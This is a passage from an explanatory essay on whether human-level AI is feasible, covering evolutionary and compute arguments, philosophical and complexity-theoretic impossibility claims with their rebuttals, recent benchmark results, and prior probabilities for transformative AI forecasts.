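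The luck could have come earlier, though. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor of those animals already had. Brains might likewise depend on some obscure feature of the shared ancestor that was extremely unlikely to arise.

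Evolution may also have needed luck later, to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human intelligence, much as an excellent chess program can't easily learn to do anything else. The fact that no other living species has reached our level is weaker evidence of such luck than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have already caused mass extinctions.

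The implications for AI depend on which step in evolution was unlikely. If it was the origin of life or of multicellular life, engineers can ignore it because they already have computers. If it was some feature of neurons that makes intelligence possible, engineers may have to find that feature themselves. Convergent evolution is most useful as evidence about the period after nervous systems appeared, which also seems most relevant to building AI.

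### Why humans arrived so late

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from these dates that intelligence is rare. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve on a planet like ours, and there is no obvious reason for that time to match how long the planet stays habitable. If it typically took far less time, we would expect to have appeared early. So either the two timescales happen to match, or intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, and Earth is a rare exception. Carter thought the second more likely.

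Shulman notes that if intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period, we would have had a strong reason to think it evolves easily. It arose later, which is evidence against very easy evolution.

The same dates also limit how many hard steps evolution needed, where a hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet's whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks. Each person has an hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. For them, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years will both have opened within a fraction of an hour. We therefore can't infer from the times how hard each lock was, but we can infer something about how many there were, because people who succeed in opening many hard locks tend to finish just before the hour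 is up.

In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period, so among planets that ever produce intelligence, the share that do so at least this early is 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as ours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
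| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Our history fits seven hard steps well enough, but not a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that there has probably been at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that getting from an ape's brain to ours did not take a long series of flukes. But the model puts no limit on how hard a single step could be, and one extremely hard step would be enough to make intelligence astronomically rare.

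The model also assumes that each hard step has a constant chance of happening once the earlier ones are complete. Carter's argument would be weaker if the timing instead depended on changes to the Earth, such as oxygen building up in the air, because intelligence could then arrive late on most Earth-like planets without being rare.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects do not "cripple" the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The self-sampling assumption gives mixed and perhaps moderate support, and they accept that under it the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. Shulman says that the likelihood ratios in this case "are not extreme", so people who start with very different priors will still disagree after considering the same evidence from octopuses.

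### What it would cost to replay evolution

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from evolutionary algorithms still depends on having enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons to estimate how much is needed.

The estimate starts with about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and gives each one a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, for a total of 10²⁴ neurons. Multiplying by ten to allow for all other animals gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time, and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million. More detailed models could need up to 10,000 times more than the electrical model, while models that treat many neurons as one system could need 1,000 times fewer than the simple model. Replaying a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the computing power needed by 10⁹.

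They report a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom seems to be a mistake. The least demanding case they describe, one operation per neuron per second, gives 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴, which is 1,000 times higher than the reported 10³¹.

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so we can convert these rates into totals and compare them with the number of operations used to train a current AI model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

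| Estimate | Operations per second | Total for a one-year replay | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end as published | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| Low end from the stated inputs | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| High end | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

The Grok 4 figure is uncertain because Epoch AI had to rely largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. Larger runs may also have taken place since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a newer model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. That figure is an informal guess, and using it would shrink the gap by a factor of less than three.

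Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach the corrected low end in about 21 years, but the growth can't continue that long on anything like present hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the same efficiency, even the corrected low end would need more energy than the Earth receives from the sun in 100,000 years.

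But engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't say whether it would be five, ten or 25.

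Other corrections raise the estimate of how much computation is needed. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used evolution's total computation, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations, as an upper bound in an influential forecast of AI. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that counting neurons leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. Evolution took place in the real world, so it needed no such simulation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates for simulating the whole Earth from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁶⁰ operations. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that very long training on fairly simple games might work instead. Shulman and Bostrom also think a specially designed environment would probably work better than a copy of nature, but nobody has shown that one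 could produce general intelligence.

The selection effect also complicates estimates of the computation needed to replay evolution. If most planets with life never produce intelligence, a single replay of Earth's history would probably fail, and engineers would have to simulate many Earths to get one success. The total computation evolution used on Earth is therefore an upper bound only if we were not unusually lucky. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* allows up to six more orders of magnitude for this. Because it is so uncertain how much computation engineers could save and how much extra they would need, Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds.

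### Why the gap says little about today's AI

AI models already match or beat people at many skills after using a tiny fraction of evolution's computation, so those skills clearly don't require all of it. AI companies are also not trying to replay evolution, so the 600-trillion-fold gap doesn't show how much more computation AI needs.

We also can't conclude that engineers are 600 trillion times more efficient than evolution, because language models learn from text written by humans, whose brains evolution had already produced. A student can learn calculus from a textbook in a year, but this doesn't show that someone without the textbook could invent calculus in a year. A fair comparison with evolution would require a system that reached human level without human data. Programs have mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, but those games have simple rules and a clear winner,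 which most of life lacks.

Comparing training with one human lifetime gives a very different result. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's forecast also included this comparison, counting the computation a brain performs as it matures. On Shulman and Bostrom's simple model of a neuron, a brain with 10¹¹ neurons performs about 6 × 10²² operations in 20 years, and Grok 4's training used around 8,000 times as many. On the realistic electrical model, training used about seven times as many operations as the brain, and on the most detailed models it used fewer.

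*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* traces the difference between the two comparisons to an assumption about whether most of the work of producing intelligence happens in learning during life or in evolving a brain that can learn so well. A lifetime is the right comparison in the first case, and evolution is in the second. Language models fit neither case neatly, because people designed their learning methods and wrote much of what they learn from.

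These biological estimates mattered more when the brain was the only intelligent system anyone could study. As a reply in *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* points out, researchers can now measure how the skills of AI systems change with the resources put into them. Those measurements are a better guide than insect neuron counts to how much more computation AI needs.

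## Has anyone proved that human-level AI is impossible?

Nobody has proved that human-level AI is impossible, though philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have been trying for more than sixty years. Someone who finds a gap in the arguments from brains or evolution can fairly say that those arguments don't prove human-level AI is possible. Showing that it is impossible takes a separate argument, just as finding a mistake in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false.

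The claim that human-level AI is impossible needs a lot of support, because it covers every machine that anyone could ever build. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) separates sceptics who say that computers cannot produce human-level language from those who say that computers may be unable to. He argues that a definite claim requires a proof, while a "may be" claim is only a conjecture or an intuition.

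### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. For a system F, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which makes G true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. He reasoned that a computer that does mathematics by running a program is equivalent to some formal system F, so it can't prove F's Gödel sentence, G. Lucas held that we can see that G is true, so we can do something that the computer can't. Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must rely on physics that no ordinary computer can imitate.

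The weak step is "we can see that G is true". We can see only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional itself. To conclude that G is true, Lucas would have to know that F is consistent. This may be possible for a short list of axioms, but a program that matched human mathematicians might be far too complicated for anyone to check. It might not even be consistent, since human mathematicians make mistakes.

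Turing (1950) had already answered a version of the argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper in which he proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in conversation. He had earlier proved that for any computer, there are yes-or-no questions about how other computers will behave that it will answer wrongly or never answer. But he pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. Also, a person who answers a question that one machine cannot has outdone only that machine, because another machine may be able to answer it.

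People have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. The rest of us can see that it is true, but this doesn't make us cleverer than Lucas.

Even if Lucas were right, a machine could outdo us at everything except recognising that its own Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers replied that if Penrose is right about the physics, engineers might build machines that use it.

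### Know-how and understanding

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill is not a matter of following rules. An experienced driver changes gear without consulting a rule, and getting a joke takes background know-how that nobody could list completely as facts. If computers can only follow explicit rules, they will always lack this background.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, because programmers did try to write the know-how down. But it doesn't follow that rules can't produce the same behaviour. A planet moves without consulting rules, yet a program can use the law of gravity to predict where the planet will be next year. Today's neural networks follow explicit rules only in the sense that they do arithmetic. Nobody gives them rules about jokes, and they learn whatever know-how they have from examples.

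The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem. When something changes, a thinker has to work out which beliefs to revise, and almost any of them might be affected. Guerzhoy notes that no computer can always solve this problem exactly, but that nobody claims people always do either. People manage with shortcuts, so a machine might too.

John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is about understanding. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also handles symbols only by their shape.

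Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and room. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still understand no Chinese. Whoever is right, Searle's story assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it doesn't show that a machine couldn't behave as human-level AI requires. Searle also did not rule out machines that understand. William Rapaport, who wrote *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes him as saying that our bodies with our brains are machines.

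The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made an earlier form of the objection, saying that a machine would not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral exam in which a machine defends the phrase "a summer's day" in its sonnet. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan equally well, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine as "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering like this.

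### Modelling a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim much more than Searle did. They argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Saba (2022), in a review under the book's own title, calls this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against such AI. Simplified from Rapaport's reconstruction, it runs:

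1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. It is mathematically impossible to build a model that predicts what a complex system will do.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.

Turbulent water is one of the simplest complex systems in their sense. The next state of such a system depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over its past behaviour loses information that matters, so statistical models can't predict it reliably.

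Rapaport's main reply is that premise 3 could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, and they say they intend it. They compare their claim to Turing's proof of the halting problem, which shows that no program can always tell whether other programs will eventually stop. Turing's proof derives a contradiction. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. Most of their evidence is that current methods fail, and in places they write only that "any existing form of mathematics" falls short.

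In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers to human-level AI would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. But eminent people have no special knowledge of what mathematicians will never discover, and, as Rapaport says, our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus. Rapaport concludes that the book shows at most a practical impossibility, given current mathematics.

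That would still matter to anyone who hoped to emulate a brain soon. But premise 2 is also doubtful, because engineers may not need to emulate a brain. For example, Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that crashed less often than they do would be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith also say that any approximate model of a complex system will drift exponentially far from the real thing. As with the double pendulum, this matters only if the machine has to follow the same path as the original. People deal with a complex world using incomplete knowledge, so it is unclear why a machine would need more. Rapaport adds that an AI might rule the world even if it failed to understand a pun.

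The book's claims about language have become harder to defend. Rapaport reports that Landgrebe and Smith consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI. They also hold that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the university announced the book. Chatbots still misjudge some conversations, so they haven't refuted the claim if "any" means every conversation without exception, but people don't meet that standard either.

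### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, unlike Landgrebe and Smith. They grant that the mind may be a form of computation, so they accept that human-level AI is possible in principle. But they claim that learning to behave like a human from data is intractable, which would make human-level AI infeasible in practice.

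Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, which would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. A faster computer hardly helps, because each extra unit of size doubles the work.

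**The problem.** Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which describes how people behave in different situations. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both encoded as strings of zeros and ones, with n as the maximum length of a situation. She has to find a program A, no larger than some limit K, that satisfies

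Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, so |B_s| / |B| is how often random guessing would succeed. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, and her chance of finding such a program may shrink in the same way.

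This is a very low bar. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would pass as human, so random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If situations have length n = 100 and the required margin over guessing is 1/n², a program needs to be right only 1.01% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that Dr. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, that she can use any learning method that exists or ever will, and that she knows a suitable program exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so the authors present their result as a lower bound on how hard the real task is.

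**The reduction.** They show that anyone who could solve this problem could also solve a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance you receive samples that pair a string x of n bits with a single bit y. You also have a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program no larger than k predicts y from x every time, or no program that small does noticeably better than a coin flip. You have to say which. This sounds easy, but work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that it is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

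1. Suppose that some method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem tractably.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. Set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a reasonable chance of producing a program that beats a coin flip, so repeated runs are almost certain to produce one. For example, if each run succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program beats a coin flip, every run must fail. Checking whether any run succeeds therefore almost certainly gives the right answer, so M would make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, M cannot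 exist.

The proof relies on a conjecture about hard problems, related to the claim that P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the engineer learns from samples of human behaviour, whereas someone emulating a brain from scans would use different information.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They add that engineers can't avoid this by building one mental capacity at a time, because any tractable way to build and join the parts would also be a tractable way to build the whole. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that van Rooij calls human-level AI "onmogelijk" (impossible). That claim is stronger than the theorem, even if the proof is sound.

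### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that D changes meaning partway through the proof. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2, M receives samples from an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble anything people do. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on those samples. Step 4 would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction.

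The proof's appendix avoids this by assuming that M learns "regardless of the distribution", but no engineer needs a method that can learn everything. Guerzhoy says that with that assumption, the theorem means only that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known for decades.

He points out that nothing in the mathematics would change if D described photographs and their labels in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have learned to do it. It would even show that no one could train a program to tell dark images from bright ones.

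The mistake is to treat a problem that is hard in general as hard in every case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is intractable in general, but trivial if the cities all lie along one straight road. Human behaviour might be one of the easy cases, because it is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof restricts D to distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this rules out too little, because it still allows distributions in which a cryptographic function produces each "behaviour", and cryptographers design such functions so that nobody can work backwards from the results.

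Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that nobody can predict the encrypted message if the data leave out the secret key, but we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from this. If the data include the intermediate steps on paper, learning may become much easier.

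A better defence would be that human thought is so open-ended that its distribution is almost as irregular as an arbitrary one. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues don't give one. They would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to account for the built-in tendencies of real learning methods, which suit some patterns better than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited natural images. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable, without claiming to have proved that it is learnable.

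The claim that current systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar is also hard to believe. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters and spaces. If a billion of them would be sensible replies to some question, random guessing would succeed less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. A chatbot that gives a sensible short reply even half the time does far better than random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become ever more complex, but then it doesn't establish whether situations as complex as those people face are already too hard.

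Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. His taxonomy from the same year adds an argument from our own existence. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, then either producing them was tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. The selection effect that weakens the evolutionary argument weakens this one too. The argument is also about producing intelligence by any route, while the theorem is about learning it from samples.

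### Turing on "a machine will never do X"

Most people who say that a machine will never do something offer no proof. Turing listed things people said machines would never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. He thought that people arrived at these claims by induction, mostly without realising it. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

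Past machines can be good evidence about the next one, but it is a mistake to treat a limit of the machines people have seen as a limit of all machines. Turing thought many of the limits people had noticed came from machines having very little memory, and memory was already growing when he wrote.

Turing was more sympathetic to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything". He agreed that her evidence gave her no reason to think otherwise, and said she was not obliged to claim everything that could be claimed. But the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate something. Lovelace was therefore entitled to withhold belief, but she would have been wrong to say that no such machine was possible.

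Recent test results show how quickly this kind of induction can fail. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a 2026 report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems between the two tests and cut their number from 50 to 43. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). But if errors were about as common in Tier 4, the 2025 score would still have been below 50% even if every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong.

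ARC-AGI-3 tests something quite different. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The organisation behind it, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score by a leading model at the March 2026 release was 0.5%. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave Astra 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. (Astra scored 99.9% on another harness with features that OpenAI had designed, but the foundation treats the lower figure as the like-for-like one.)

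Someone who saw 5% and 0.5% and concluded that AI would never do these things would have been wrong within about a year in the first case and six months in the second. But believers in human-level AI also rely on induction when they argue that machines have passed every test so far and so will pass the rest. That argument generalises from the tests people happen to have set, which tend to be ones that a computer can mark. The two results refute the claim that machines could never do these tasks, but not the view of van Rooij and colleagues, who expect AI to look impressive on tests and then turn out to differ from people under more rigorous testing.

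### Has it already happened?

If human-level AI already exists, any proof that it is impossible must contain a mistake. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does exist in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent.

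Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives some of their evidence. In a Turing test in March 2025, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. Turing had predicted only that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Language models have also performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped leading mathematicians prove theorems.

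Chen and colleagues don't rest their case on a single decisive test. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they set out three levels of evidence:

| Level | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation |
| Expert | Perform at olympiad gold-medal level, solve PhD-level problems in several fields and reason competently about creative and practical matters |
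| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They say that leading language models already meet the first two. They think it would be unfair to demand the third of a machine, because few people reach it. This is reasonable, since we consider people intelligent even if they haven't revolutionised physics.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "human-level" means. A stricter definition requires a system to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and an impressive list of successes doesn't show that. In March 2026, a month after *Nature* published the commentary, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose environments can all be solved by people. That is strong evidence that AI had not yet met the stricter definition. Chen and colleagues could reply that individual people also have large gaps in their abilities. But the models' gap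 was in coping with unfamiliar situations, an ability many people would consider central to general intelligence. Astra's later score narrowed that gap considerably, though the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

In extracts from their commentary, posted as *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), Chen and colleagues also object to sceptics' hypotheses that are revised after each new success so that they always predict failure just beyond what machines can do now. They call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Van Rooij and colleagues are open to this charge when they write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. If every success is taken to show that the test was inadequate, no result could ever count in the machine's favour.

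Sceptics are sometimes right to reject a test after a machine has passed it, because the questions may have been in its training data. But suppose a sceptic predicted that machines would fail a test because they lack common sense, and then one passes without having seen the questions. Either the machine has common sense or the test didn't require it, so the sceptic's reason for predicting failure was wrong.

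Anyone who firmly claims that human-level AI will never exist, or that it already does, should therefore name in advance a test result that would change their mind. Those who say it already exists should choose tests that current systems might fail, rather than ones they have already passed. Someone who only doubts both claims doesn't have to name a test, but should still say what evidence would persuade them if they want others to look for it.

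## Do forecasts of transformative AI need extraordinary evidence?

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who hear that it may arrive this century often reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes this maxim to mean that a claim with a low prior probability needs strong evidence before anyone should find it credible. On this reading, the maxim follows from Bayes' rule, so believers and sceptics can both accept it.

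An ordinary report can be very strong evidence. If a newspaper prints the winning lottery number and it matches your ticket, you should believe that you've won, even if your chance was one in ten million. A newspaper that gets one number in a hundred wrong would hardly ever print yours by mistake, so the match is about a billion times more likely if you won than if you lost. Nobody has evidence that strong about the future of AI, so conclusions about it depend heavily on the prior probability, and the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence doesn't provide one.

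### Why the forecast sounds wild

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asked how low the prior probability of transformative AI should be. He was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. He was considering AI that could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and he estimated a more than 10% chance of it by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His first reaction to such forecasts had been that they would need very good arguments.

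Karnofsky suggests that people react this way when a simple view of a claim makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder tells you her start-up will be the next Google, you think of all the start-ups that didn't become Google. That gives you a low prior, which she can try to overcome by explaining what makes her start-up different.

One way to get a low prior for transformative AI is to count centuries. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15–30%. But humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

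He replies that centuries aren't alike. For most of the human past, populations were tiny and technology barely accumulated, whereas the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. He finds it reasonable to think that people will launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it happens. Raising that to 15–30% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, compared with millions for someone who starts at 1 in 10 million. But the 1 in 1,000 figure depends largely on the assumption that people will settle the galaxy, and anyone who doubts that should start lower.

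Counting centuries is also a poor guide to the narrower claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2100, because a technology can transform the world without making its century the most important in history, as the steam engine did in the eighteenth century.

The history of economic growth is another reason to doubt these forecasts. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, and Karnofsky thinks transformative AI could raise this to 100% or more. The economy would then double in a year or less, rather than in the 23 years it takes at 3% growth. He considers this a reasonable objection, especially to forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He answers that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history as a whole, and that one projection of this acceleration has the economy growing by more than 30% a year at some point between 2043 and 2065. He doesn't treat the projection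 as his main forecast.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an example of why that caution is wise. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

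People also object that technologists have always thought human-level AI was just around the corner. Karnofsky cites a review of past forecasts, which found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. One period of failed optimism is a reason to discount bold forecasts a little, but it isn't a long run of false alarms. (Open Philanthropy produced this review and much of the other research Karnofsky relies on, as he discloses.)

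### What 64 years of failure are worth

A sceptic can also point out that researchers have tried to build human-level AI for decades and failed. Karnofsky answers with figures from Davidson's report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson asked what someone should have believed in 2021 if they had been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort was going into it and that it hadn't succeeded yet. *Semi-informative priors* puts the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

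He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from nothing but the number of days on which it has risen. For AI, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule begins with a 50% chance in the first year, which implies a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson rejects this because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. He replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

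m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson's best guess for N is about 300. He counts 64 failed years through the end of 2020, which leaves 16 years to the end of 2036. The chance of failing in all 16 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/379, or 4.2%. Counting 65 failures and the next 15 years instead gives 15/379, or 4.0%.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
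|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% |

The first-year chance matters most and is hard to justify. Davidson looks for comparable efforts, such as 11 major successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak and favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

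The start date matters less than one might expect. If serious efforts began only in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, the estimate rises from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC cuts it to 0.2%, but only if a year in ancient Egypt counts as much as a year of modern research. Weighting each year by its technological progress raises it to about 3%.

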